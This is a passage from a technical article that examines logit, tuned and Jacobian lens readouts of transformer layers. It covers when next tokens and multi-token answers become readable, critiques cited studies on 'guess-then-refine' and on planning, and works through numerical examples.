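| 3 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 16.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 17.0 | 24.6 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 3.7 |
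| 12 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 3.0 |
| Never | | | 53.0 |

"Correct" here must refer to the token that came next in the text. If Balogh had compared the readouts with the model's final prediction, both lenses would score 100 percent after layer 12 instead of 39.0 percent. The table therefore shows when the correct token becomes readable, which is not quite the same as when the model settles on its own answer.

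The tuned lens is more accurate than the logit lens at every layer before the last, by up to 8.2 percentage points at layer 7. Of the tokens that the model finally gets right, the tuned lens can have at most 42 percent right at layer 6 (16.2 out of 39.0), and the logit lens at most 22 percent. With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly up to layer 5 and fastest from layer 8 to layer 10, where the tuned lens gains 5.3 points per layer.

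Balogh calls the last column "first lock-in", but a token can rank first at one layer and lose that rank at a later one. The column's entries for the embedding and the twelve layers add up to 46.9 percent of tokens, while the model's final prediction is correct for only 39.0 percent. So for about 8 percent of all tokens, or about one in six of those that were ever correct, the tuned lens ranked the right token first at some layer but the model ended up predicting something else.

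### Turning ranks into layer numbers

For questions about settling, the token to follow is the one that the model finally predicts. Suppose that in a six-layer model this token has the following ranks:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 900 | 40 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first crossing is the earliest layer at which the token reaches a chosen rank, which in this example is layer 3 for rank 1 and layer 2 for the top 100. The settling layer is the layer from which the token stays at rank 1, here layer 5. Belrose and colleagues call this layer the prediction depth, and some other papers call the same event saturation.

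The first crossing cannot come after the settling layer, and chance affects it more because the token has to reach the top at only one layer. Gupta and colleagues mainly report first crossings, which they take as the minimum computation needed to produce a token. They also measured the last crossing and found similar patterns.

The two measures can respond differently to the same change in a task. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) used the logit lens on a 12-layer GPT-2 that answered questions from three or five documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document was in the middle, the correct token first reached the top at about the same layer as when the document was elsewhere, but the model took more layers to settle on it. The results are preliminary and come from one small model.

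The settling layer also depends on the lens. Belrose and colleagues computed the settling layer for each example in eleven multiple-choice and classification tasks on Pythia-12B, and compared it with when in training the model's answer to that example stopped changing. With the tuned lens, examples that the model learned later also settled at later layers, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across the tasks. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight of the eleven tasks. On one of them, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so the two lenses ordered the same examples very differently.

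Other measures describe one layer across many prompts. The top-1 match rate is the share of prompts for which the readout at that layer ranks the model's final token first, and the decision flip rate is the share for which it does not. In the six-layer example, the prompt counts as a match at layers 3, 5 and 6 and as a flip at layers 1, 2 and 4.

Over the same set of prompts, the flip rate and the match rate add up to 100 percent. The rates for a single token need not, because Gupta and colleagues group the flip rate by the token that the readout ranks first at the intermediate layer, and the match rate by the token that the model finally predicts. Suppose the readout at layer 5 ranks "the" first for 70 of 100 prompts. The final prediction is "the" for 20 prompts, and 18 of these already had it at layer 5. The match rate for "the" is then 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, even though 52 of the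 70 early guesses of "the" change to another token by the final layer, a flip rate of 74 percent.

### What averages hide

Published curves usually average over thousands of prompts, which can make sudden changes look gradual. For example, in a 12-layer model given ten prompts, the final token for each prompt might jump from rank 500 to rank 1 at a single layer and stay there. The jump comes at layer 3 for the first prompt, layer 4 for the second, and so on up to layer 12 for the tenth. The match rate then rises by 10 percentage points per layer, and the mean rank falls just as steadily. At layer 7, five tokens are at rank 1 and five at rank 500, so the mean is 250.5, although no token is ever near that rank.

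A few prompts can also dominate a mean rank. If the final token is at rank 1 for 99 prompts and at rank 10,001 for one, the mean rank is 101, even though the match rate is 99 percent.

Averaging the layer numbers themselves causes a similar problem. If half of the prompts settle at layer 2 of 32 and half at layer 30, the average settling layer is 16, though no prompt settles there. Reporting the spread of settling layers along with the average would show this.

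Balogh's last column shows that the first correct readouts are spread widely over the layers, with no layer accounting for more than 6.2 percent of tokens. The smooth rise in accuracy is therefore the sum of many separate changes at different depths. Only the rank curves of individual tokens would show whether each token climbed slowly through the ranks before it reached the top.

### What a readout leaves open

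Both lenses give correlational evidence, since the model never uses the readouts. Kongmanee points out that middle layers may do work that doesn't show up in token scores, and that a poor logit-lens result doesn't mean the answer is missing from the hidden state. A similar caution applies to information at other positions, as the "plasma" example shows.

Another weakness of the tuned lens is that its trained map can add information the layer has not computed. In Balogh's table, the tuned lens is correct for 3.5 percent of tokens at the embedding, compared with 0.7 percent for the logit lens. No layer has run at that point, so the extra correct predictions must come from the trained map, which can learn which words are common or which words tend to follow a given word. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that a lens trained on the model's own output,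 unlike one trained on the correct answers, cannot learn anything beyond what the model has already computed. This is reasonable for the model as a whole, because training does not reward the lens for predicting better than the final layer, but it does not hold for each layer separately.

A newer method avoids training on the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens:

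JacobianLens(h_l) = U N(J_l h_l)

The matrix J_l describes how a small change in the hidden state after layer l would change the final hidden state, on average. The average covers 1,000 texts and includes effects at the current and later positions. A token therefore scores highly if the hidden state tends to make the model produce it now or later. If J_l is the identity matrix, the method reduces to the logit lens.

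The paper applies this lens mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It samples 25 layers and gives their depth on a scale from 0 to 100. Up to a depth of about 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about 92, they often show concepts the model is working with, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. In one test, the model had to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top token over a range of layers, and the next piece of the word, "edly", became the top token only in the last layers.

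The noise in the early layers could mean that the lens fails there, as the researchers note. But a test without the lens suggests that something does change at around layer 38. They replaced a country name in the input with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers the hidden state varied in proportion to the blend, but from about layer 38 onwards it lay close to one country or the other. This supports the lower boundary, though the test concerns how the model interprets an input word, not when it settles on an output.

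For calculations with several steps, the choice of lens affects what appears in the middle layers. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. In the Jacobian lens, 21 ranked first at a depth of about 71, then 42 about eight points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed this order. The paper found that on prompts like this, with unspoken steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the final output. Its training rewards this because any clue to the final answer reduces the divergence. If a tuned lens ranked "49" first at a depth of 75, the hidden state would contain enough information to predict 49, but the model might still have to do the last addition.

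## Readouts on ordinary text: function words before content words

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow next-word predictions through four open models: the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, and Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 each. They took paragraphs from English Wikipedia, cut each at a random point between two words, and gave the model the text before the cut. Some prompts are two words long ("Volume production") and others are several sentences long. For each prompt, they computed the readout at the last position after every layer, using lenses that Belrose and colleagues had trained and released.

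### Common tokens in the early readouts

The researchers first sorted each model's vocabulary into four buckets by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The figures below are ranges because the models split text into tokens differently.

| Frequency rank of the token | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 23–25% |
| 11 to 100 | 16–20% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 16–21% |
| Above 1,000 | 35–40% |

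After the first of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens for more than 75 percent of prompts. The model's final prediction was one of these ten for 33 percent. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 57 and 30 percent. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common ranked first for about 10 percent of prompts in the early layers and for roughly four times as many at the end.

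Most early guesses changed by the final layer. When Pythia-6.9B's first-layer readout was one of the ten most common tokens, the final prediction was a different token almost 80 percent of the time, and it nearly always differed when the readout was outside the 1,000 most common. Readouts from later layers differed from the final prediction less often.

Gupta and colleagues call their account of this "guess-then-refine". Early layers have integrated little context, so they predict tokens that are common in any text, and later layers replace these with tokens that fit the specific text.

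If Pythia-6.9B's first-layer readout ranks a common token first for about 75 percent of prompts, and a fifth of those guesses survive to the final layer, then about 15 percent of all prompts have a common token as their final prediction and had it at rank 1 after the first layer. Common tokens make up 33 percent of final predictions, so a little under half of them were at rank 1 after one layer.

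### The order of the word classes

In a second experiment, the researchers traced the rank of the model's final predicted token back through the layers. They used spaCy, a language-processing program, to label the predicted word as a determiner, adposition (in English, mostly prepositions), punctuation mark, adjective, verb or noun. Each model received 100,000 prompts per class.

On average, determiners first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 of 32 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. Adpositions and punctuation also reached it early, while adjectives, verbs and nouns took until about layer 20. The other two models showed the same division between function words and content words.

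These timings are for words the model has not yet produced, so they do not conflict with the finding that probes can recover an input word's part-of-speech tag from the first layers.

### Does the lens create the pattern?

With the logit lens, most of the early layers' guesses fall outside the 1,000 most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing on early layers. That is plausible, because even a readout that picked tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would land outside the top 1,000 about 98 percent of the time. But the evidence for common early guesses then comes from the tuned lens alone, and a trained lens can add information of its own. In Balogh's results for GPT-2 Small, a tuned lens predicted some words correctly before any layer had run.

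One of the reasons the researchers give for trusting the lens is that training uses the same objective at every layer, so a lens biased towards common tokens should favour them throughout, whereas they dominate only the early readouts. This rules out a constant bias, but not one that grows when the hidden state is uninformative, which would also show up mainly in early layers.

They also averaged the probability that each readout gave to every token in Pythia-6.9B's vocabulary over many prompts, and compared these averages with those of the final output. The tuned lens matched the final averages closely even in early layers, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. They conclude that the tuned lens does not assign extra probability to common tokens.

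However, a close match is what the training should produce anyway. Suppose the lens at layer l could add a separate constant c_v to the score of each token v. The derivative of the average KL divergence with respect to c_v would be

average of q_l(v) − average of p(v)

where q_l is the readout and p the model's final distribution. At the minimum this is zero, so the two averages are equal. The real tuned lens has less freedom, because its offset has only as many entries as the hidden state and passes through the normalisation step, so the match is approximate. The gap between these averages is the bias that Belrose and colleagues had already found to be small for the tuned lens.

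Nor do matching averages show that the right token ranks first. Take two prompts with these final predictions, and a lens that cannot tell the prompts apart:

| | "day" | "city" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, prompt 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Final output, prompt 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Readout, both prompts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average probabilities match exactly for all three words, but "the" ranks first in both readouts and in neither final output. This is a flip rate of 100 percent, which comparing the averages could not reveal.

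In English text, "the" accounts for 4 to 5 percent of tokens, so it weighs heavily in the lens's training objective. As the most direct check, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, which brought it down to about the level of a token in the 101-to-1,000 bucket. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent token at rank 1.

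This makes it unlikely that "the" appears early just because the training rewarded that particular token so often. But the test held back only one common token, and common tokens tend to rise and fall together. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a single vector d that encodes how common every token is. They chose d by least squares so that

U d ≈ log(frequency of each token)

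up to a constant, where U is the unembedding. Applying the softmax to U d then gives back approximately the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text. This worked in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, for models from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters.

Moving a hidden state along d therefore raises the scores of common tokens in general. In the retrained lens, the comma, "of" and "and" kept their full weight, so training could still favour a shift along d, which would also raise the score of "the". Reducing the weight of all the common tokens at once would be a better test.

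### When the hidden state says little

A more basic reason for a lens to show common tokens is that, without context, the best prediction is to give each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) make this point in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* and found that translation models predict roughly these frequencies early in training, before they have learned much about the language.

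The same reasoning applies to a lens. A lens that cannot distinguish between prompts has to give the same distribution for all of them, and the one with the lowest average KL divergence is the mean of the model's final outputs (the third row of the table above). If the lens can distinguish some groups of prompts, its best readout is roughly the mean within each group. Common tokens are likely to rank highest in these means because they have some probability in many contexts, while "day" or "city" has a high probability in only a few.

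Gupta and colleagues explain the early guesses in nearly the same way, arguing that common tokens are the safest choice when context is missing. However, this explains the lens's behaviour at least as well as the model's. The readouts suggest that early states contain too little usable information to predict most rare words, but they don't establish that those states contain a guess of "the".

The preference for common tokens could also come from later layers. If layers 10 to 32 raise the score of "the" on every prompt, the tuned lens's offset at layer 1 will include that increase, although layer 1 did not produce it. Some of the preference may come from the prediction step after the last layer. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that bias parameters in this step adjust the output for word frequency in BERT and GPT-2.

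The logit lens mostly shows rare tokens at the first layer, which suggests that first-layer states don't yet point strongly along the frequency direction d. If they did, the logit lens should show common tokens as the tuned lens does, because both use the same unembedding. The early layers might still encode a preference for common tokens in some other form, which the tuned lens's matrix then translates.

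At the last layer, models do fall back on word frequency when context gives them little to go on. Liu and colleagues split the final state y, taken just before the unembedding, into two perpendicular parts:

y = λ d + y_context

λ measures how strongly word frequency enters the prediction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (full weight). It was low for the prompt "In the Louvre, we can find the" and higher for "In this world, we can find the". Averaged over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through.

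The researchers define λ only for the final state. Measuring the same component after every layer, without a trained lens, would help show where the preference for common tokens enters. The encoding drifts between layers, which would complicate the result, but if the component grew mainly in late layers, that would be evidence against an early statistical guess.

### What the first layer computes

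Some evidence supports early next-token prediction inside the model. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for a small set of parameters that can make bigram predictions, which use only the current token to predict the next one. After "in", for example, "the" is a good bigram prediction whatever came before. They kept the embedding, unembedding and normalisation parameters intact and set as many of the others to zero as possible.

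In Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters and GPT-2 models with up to 774 million, about 10 million parameters were enough to approximate a bigram model, regardless of model size. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable each token is under a model, had a correlation above 0.95 between the reduced models and a true bigram model. In Pythia-1B, just 0.17 percent of the parameters outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959. The largest concentration of these parameters was in the first layer's feed-forward network.

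Finding such a subset is weak evidence on its own, because the search also found subsets with fairly high correlations in untrained models, especially when those models were given trained embeddings. Removing the subset from a fully trained model severely damaged its predictions, which is stronger evidence. Chang and Bergen also fitted linear maps from each layer's hidden states to the input embeddings and to the final states. In both GPT-2 Large (36 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers), the first layer sharply rotated the states away from the current token and towards the next-token prediction.

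A lens reading first-layer states therefore probably recovers some information about the prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that 43 percent of Llama-3-8B's first-layer guesses fall outside the ten most common tokens, whereas a lens that recovered nothing would show the same token for every prompt. Still, the guess may reflect only the current word. If the prompt ends in "in" and the model finally predicts "the", the first-layer readout may be correct simply because "the" often follows "in".

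### Part of speech or frequency?

Determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks are among the most common tokens in English. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their frequency alone could explain why these tokens appear early.

Suppose the readout after layer 1 of a 32-layer model shows "the" for every one of 1,000 prompts. The model finally predicts "the" for 100 of them and "a" for 40. The 100 prompts that end in "the" all have their first crossing at layer 1, because the default guess happens to be right. The 40 that end in "a" have theirs at layer 15 on average. The average for determiners is then

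(100 × 1 + 40 × 15) / 140 = 5

If nouns reach rank 1 at layer 20, the example reproduces the reported gap between determiners and content words. But the first-layer readout has not differed between prompts.

Measuring the last crossing instead of the first would not solve this problem. It would ignore early appearances at rank 1 that do not last, but a default guess of "the" can stay at rank 1 until another token overtakes it. When the model's final prediction is "the", another token may never overtake it, and the settling layer is then still layer 1.

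To correct for a default guess, one can compare how often "the" ranks first at each layer when the model finally predicts "the" with how often it ranks first when the model finally predicts something else. In the example both rates are 100 percent at layer 1, so the readout gives no evidence about the final prediction. If the rates at layer 5 were 90 and 30 percent, the readout would have begun to distinguish the two groups of prompts. A stricter comparison would use only prompts that end in the same word, so that bigram predictions could not explain the difference.

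To separate part of speech from frequency, a study would have to compare equally common words from different classes, perhaps the preposition "among" and the noun "music" if their frequencies match. If prepositions still reached rank 1 earlier across many such pairs, frequency could not be the whole explanation. If the gap disappeared, the reported order would be mainly an effect of frequency. The study should also match the words' final probabilities, since a word predicted with 90 percent probability may well emerge earlier than one predicted with 30 percent. Enough pairs could be hard to find, because few nouns are as common as "of" and few determiners are rare.

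None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison on a left-to-right model. The closest is *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024), which calculates the best layer at which to stop for each token in a translation model and averages it by part of speech. The more frequent classes did not exit earlier overall. Among the frequent classes, nouns and adjectives exited earlier, while punctuation, at 0.12 percent of tokens, exited earliest.

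The early nouns may not contradict the order that Gupta and colleagues found, because the analysis compares the frequencies of whole classes, and nouns can be a common class even though most individual nouns are rare. The tasks also differ. Translation could favour nouns because the source sentence often determines the noun, while the choice between "a" and "the" may depend more on the grammar of the target language.

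An older result has the same confound. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) measured how much preceding text language models needed to predict different kinds of words. Content words needed more than function words, and infrequent words needed more than frequent ones, with words that occurred fewer than 800 times in the training data benefiting from over 200 tokens of context. The study analyzed word class and frequency separately, so its results don't show whether nouns need more context because they are nouns or because they are less common. It also measured context length, not the number of layers.

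Liu and colleagues found direct evidence that frequency can decide between a punctuation mark and a content word at the final layer. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a word problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", the model ranked a comma first and gave "invited" a probability of 16 percent. When they reduced only the frequency component of the final state, by multiplying λ by 0.65, "invited" moved to rank 1. The model then counted the host as well as the guests and reached the correct answer. This is a single example, and the intervention came after all the layers had run, so it does not explain the gap between layers 5 and 20.

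Gupta and colleagues use factual answers to separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. Every token in an answer such as "New York City" is part of a name, so the distinction between function words and content words cannot explain a difference in timing between "New" and "City".

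## Readouts on facts whose answers span several tokens

A model produces the three tokens of "New York City" in separate passes, so each token has its own first crossing. Gupta and colleagues compared these crossings on MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts. They grouped the facts by whether the answer was one, two or three tokens long and kept only the prompts the model completed correctly. For each answer token, they recorded the first crossing for rank 1 under the tuned lens.

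### The first token takes the most layers

In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer first reached rank 1 near layer 27 of 32 on average, the second near layer 20 and the third near layer 12. In Llama-3-8B, the first token of a longer answer also appeared at a much later layer than the tokens after it.

Single-token answers reached rank 1 near layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and near layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. The first token of a longer answer didn't reach rank 1 until about layer 25 in both models. This delay needs explaining, as does the fact that the later tokens of an answer need fewer layers than the first.

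The top-1 match rates showed a similar pattern. In early layers, the readout agreed with the final prediction much more often for later tokens than for first tokens. The difference was largest in Pythia-6.9B, for the second token of two-token answers and the third token of three-token answers. However, the match rates depend on the same lens, so they are not an independent check.

### Different facts at different positions

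The averages for the first and second tokens do not cover the same facts. These are the numbers of prompts behind them:

| Answer token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only token | 1,397 | 1,868 |
| First of two | 353 | 1,086 |
| Second of two | 2,085 | 2,378 |
| First of three | 409 | 353 |
| Second of three | 846 | 756 |
| Third of three | 924 | 724 |

There are more second-token prompts than first-token prompts, which would be impossible if a second token counted only after Pythia had produced the first one itself. At least 1,732 of the 2,085 second-token prompts must therefore come from facts whose first token Pythia got wrong. Those prompts presumably already included the correct first token.

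This could distort the comparison considerably. Suppose that for the 353 facts with a correct first token, the second token appears at layer 24 on average, and for the other 1,732 at layer 10. The overall average is then

(353 × 24 + 1,732 × 10) / 2,085 ≈ 12.4

A first token at layer 25 and a second at layer 12 would look like a large drop, even if the second token came only one layer earlier in the facts that appear in both groups. The bias could also go the other way, because a model has probably learned the facts it cannot start on its own less well, which might delay their second tokens. The analysis would avoid this problem if it included only facts with every token correct and subtracted one token's first crossing from the other's within each fact.

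Tokenizers tend to reserve single tokens for common strings, so "France" is more likely to be one token than the name of a little-known town. Single-token answers may therefore appear at earlier layers because they are more common or belong to better-known facts, rather than because they are shorter.

### When the answer is wrong

Gupta and colleagues analysed wrong answers separately because it is harder to tell where they end. A model might continue "The capital of USA is" with the wrong city, or with a phrase like "the best city in the world". They let the models write five or six tokens, then used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to pick out the continuations that stated a false fact and mark where each answer ended.

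In all four models, the second token of a wrong two-token answer still took fewer layers than the first, as did the third token of a wrong three-token answer. But wrong multi-token answers no longer took more layers on average than wrong single-token answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token takes less effort when a model recalls something other than the correct fact.

This fits poorly with their explanation for correct answers, that the model has to anticipate the tokens that complete the name. A model that wrongly names New York as the capital has just as much of the name to anticipate as when New York is the right answer. The result therefore suggests that length alone does not delay the first token. Wrong answers may often be famous names that the model defaults to, and these could appear early for the same reason that common words do in ordinary text. Comparing how common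 the right and wrong names are would test this.

### Planning or predictability

The later tokens may be early simply because the first token makes them easy to predict. The information that a token carries, in bits, is

−log2 P(token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

Suppose the early layers have determined only that the answer is an American city, leaving 16 equally likely candidates. Two of them, New York City and New Orleans, begin with "New".

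| Token | Probability | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "New" | 2/16 | 3 bits |
| "York", after "New" | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "City", after "New York" | 1 | 0 bits |

Choosing the full name takes four bits, three of which are needed to choose "New". On the second pass, "New" is already in the input, so the layers have only one bit left to work out, and on the third pass they have none. Layer numbers that fall with each pass, such as 27, 20 and 12, would follow without any planning.

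Gupta and colleagues found that single-token answers settle at earlier layers than the first token of longer answers, and predictability does not explain this. If "Chicago" is on the same list and takes one token, it carries four bits, one more than "New", so it should need at least as many layers. Planning could explain the result if the model has to settle on the whole name before it can rank "New" first, but so could the differences in frequency and familiarity.

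The written tokens are a simpler explanation than planning for why the third token, "City", appears as early as layer 12. Results from later layers can reach earlier layers only through the written tokens, so a plan could help "City" appear at layer 12 only if the model had formed it in the first eleven layers of an earlier pass. On the first pass, "New" did not rank first until about layer 27.

Names that differ only at the end would help separate the two accounts. "University of Oxford" and "University of Cambridge" share their first two words, so most of the information comes last. If predictability sets the depth, "University" should appear in an early layer and "Oxford" in a late one. If the model first settles on the whole name, "University" should also appear late. A second test would compare single-token answers with the first tokens of longer answers, matched for frequency in text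 and final probability. If the first tokens still took more layers, answer length would be a better explanation than frequency.

### How much the first token settles

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of each answer token, which is the average number of bits the token carries under the model's own probabilities. When Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, entropy was highest at the first answer token and dropped sharply after it. The first token's entropy alone distinguished right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, and much better than the entropy of the second or third token.

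Sok and colleagues then supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers span several tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined.

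A correct first token also reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer beforehand. To control for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their cues, so that every token served once as a correct start and once as an incorrect one. They compared starts to which the model had assigned about the same probability, and used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

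So the rest of the answer depends on the question as well as the cue, and the model is not just completing a familiar phrase. Sok and colleagues measured outputs rather than layers, but their result makes the large number of second-token prompts in the MQuAKE experiment less surprising, because models can often finish a name that they fail to start.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) also found that entropy was near zero at most steps and spiked where the answer began. Some of that spike can come from wording. If a model splits its probability between "Saint" and "St", it is uncertain about the spelling, not the place. In the MQuAKE experiment, "New" may similarly have to overtake "the" or "Manhattan", which could also begin true continuations, but these are no longer alternatives once "New" is in the text.

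However, the first token does not always determine the rest. The same paper examined errors that models make despite having the correct answer available. In about 80 percent of them, the first token matched the correct answer but the continuation was wrong. This does not contradict the cueing results, because cueing can repair an error only if the model started with the wrong token. Gupta and colleagues included only correct tokens, so their analysis leaves out cases where the continuation went wrong.

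### Later tokens in an earlier hidden state

If a model plans ahead, the hidden state from which it predicts "New" must also contain information about "York". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, looked for such information in GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. In one example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they tried to recover "York" from the hidden state at "in".

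Their most successful method moved the saved hidden state into an unrelated run of the model. For each layer, they trained a prompt of ten artificial token vectors, replaced the hidden state at its last position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. This recovered the token after the next one with just over 48 percent accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a bigram baseline. Accuracy for that token peaked at layer 14 of 28, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer.

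The 48 percent measures the saved state together with the token "New", which the new run receives before it has to predict "York". Linear maps that used only the hidden state were right about 25 percent of the time at layer 14. Pal and colleagues suggest that only the model's own later layers can decode some of the information, but the extra token could also account for part of the gap. Running the trained prompt with "New" but without the saved state would show how much.

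Later tokens were recovered about as accurately for named entities of several tokens as for other text, or slightly less accurately. If models planned names as units, accuracy should be higher for names. For these entities, it was 44, 42 and 37 percent at one, two and three tokens beyond the next. Accuracy depended much more on the model's confidence. For the token after next, accuracy rose from 26 percent when the model gave its next token a probability below 30 percent to 95 percent when that probability was above 90 percent.

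Information about "York" could also be a by-product of predicting "New". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is useful only at later ones. With breadcrumbs, information that helps predict the current token also happens to help later. A representation of New York at "in" would be a breadcrumb, since it helps predict "New" and then "York".

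In ordinary training, an error in predicting "York" also adjusts the computation at "in". Wu and colleagues blocked this signal, so that the model learned at each position only to predict the next token. They call this myopic training. For a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the resulting losses (lower is better) were:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

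The myopic model never learned to prepare for later tokens, but it kept about 94 percent of the benefit of earlier positions, (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28). Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what small models carry forward. On an artificial task that required advance computation, ordinary training did produce pre-caching. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B are larger than any model in the study, so they may pre-cache more.

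Evidence from a newer model also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps on the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that served the immediate next token.

How far models look ahead depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that computation before the output mainly concerned the next few tokens in models trained on text from a formal grammar, but reached further in path-finding problems. In a task where models generated random samples, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that the signal for future tokens fell sharply with distance. At the sampled tokens, early to middle layers reflected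 the current token and only later layers reflected future ones, so the early layers of the next pass cannot use that information.

### What would count as planning an answer

Being able to read "York" early does not show that the model uses it to choose "New". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a particular later token and shapes the words before that token to fit. They tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next.

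The researchers studied the internals of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". The researchers identified internal features that represented the planned noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default.

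One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit spread over several tokens, and so not need to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same models choose between "is" and "are" to fit a number that follows, where a stored unit is much less plausible. The objection is harder to answer for "New York City", because "New" is part of the name rather than a separate word that has to agree with it. A model that stores the name as one unit would produce "New" first and have the rest available, without reasoning backwards from "City".

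*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) offers a test that could apply to longer answers. The test is to find a feature that encodes a future token, subtract it from the hidden state and have the model generate the text again. The model counts as planning only if this changes the next token and at least one token between it and the future one. For "New York City", removing a feature for "City" would have to change both "New" and "York". A two-token answer can never pass, because no token lies in between. Even if a three-token name passes, the feature could represent the whole city and not the word "City".

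Experiments on longer-range planning also show why the causal step matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that nearly all the open models it tested encoded information at a line break that could be used for planning, but still relied on the last word of the previous line when generating. These included Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion.

### Answers that rise and fall again

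In Balogh's results for GPT-2 Small, a token can reach rank 1 and then lose it. Questions with several correct answers show one way this could happen. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both with 32 layers, to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the model has to recall suitable answers and avoid repeating earlier ones.

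The researchers applied the unembedding to what each attention and feed-forward component added at the last position, and tracked the scores of the first token of each answer. After attention had brought in information about the subject, the feed-forward networks raised the scores of all three answers from the middle layers on, including those the model had already given. From about layer 28, both attention and feed-forward components lowered the scores of the answers already given. In the last layers, scores rose again, mostly for answers not yet given.

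To find out what triggered the suppression, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers. The late feed-forward networks then suppressed those answers less, but also gave less support to new ones. The earlier answers therefore help the model recall new answers as well as avoid repeats.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model has listed Beijing and is about to write a second Chinese city. "Shanghai" reaches rank 1 at layer 22, "Beijing" overtakes it at layer 24, and suppression of "Beijing" puts "Shanghai" back at rank 1 from layer 29 onward. The first crossing for "Shanghai" is layer 22, but its settling layer is 29. A readout at layer 26 would show "Beijing", which the model does not write next.

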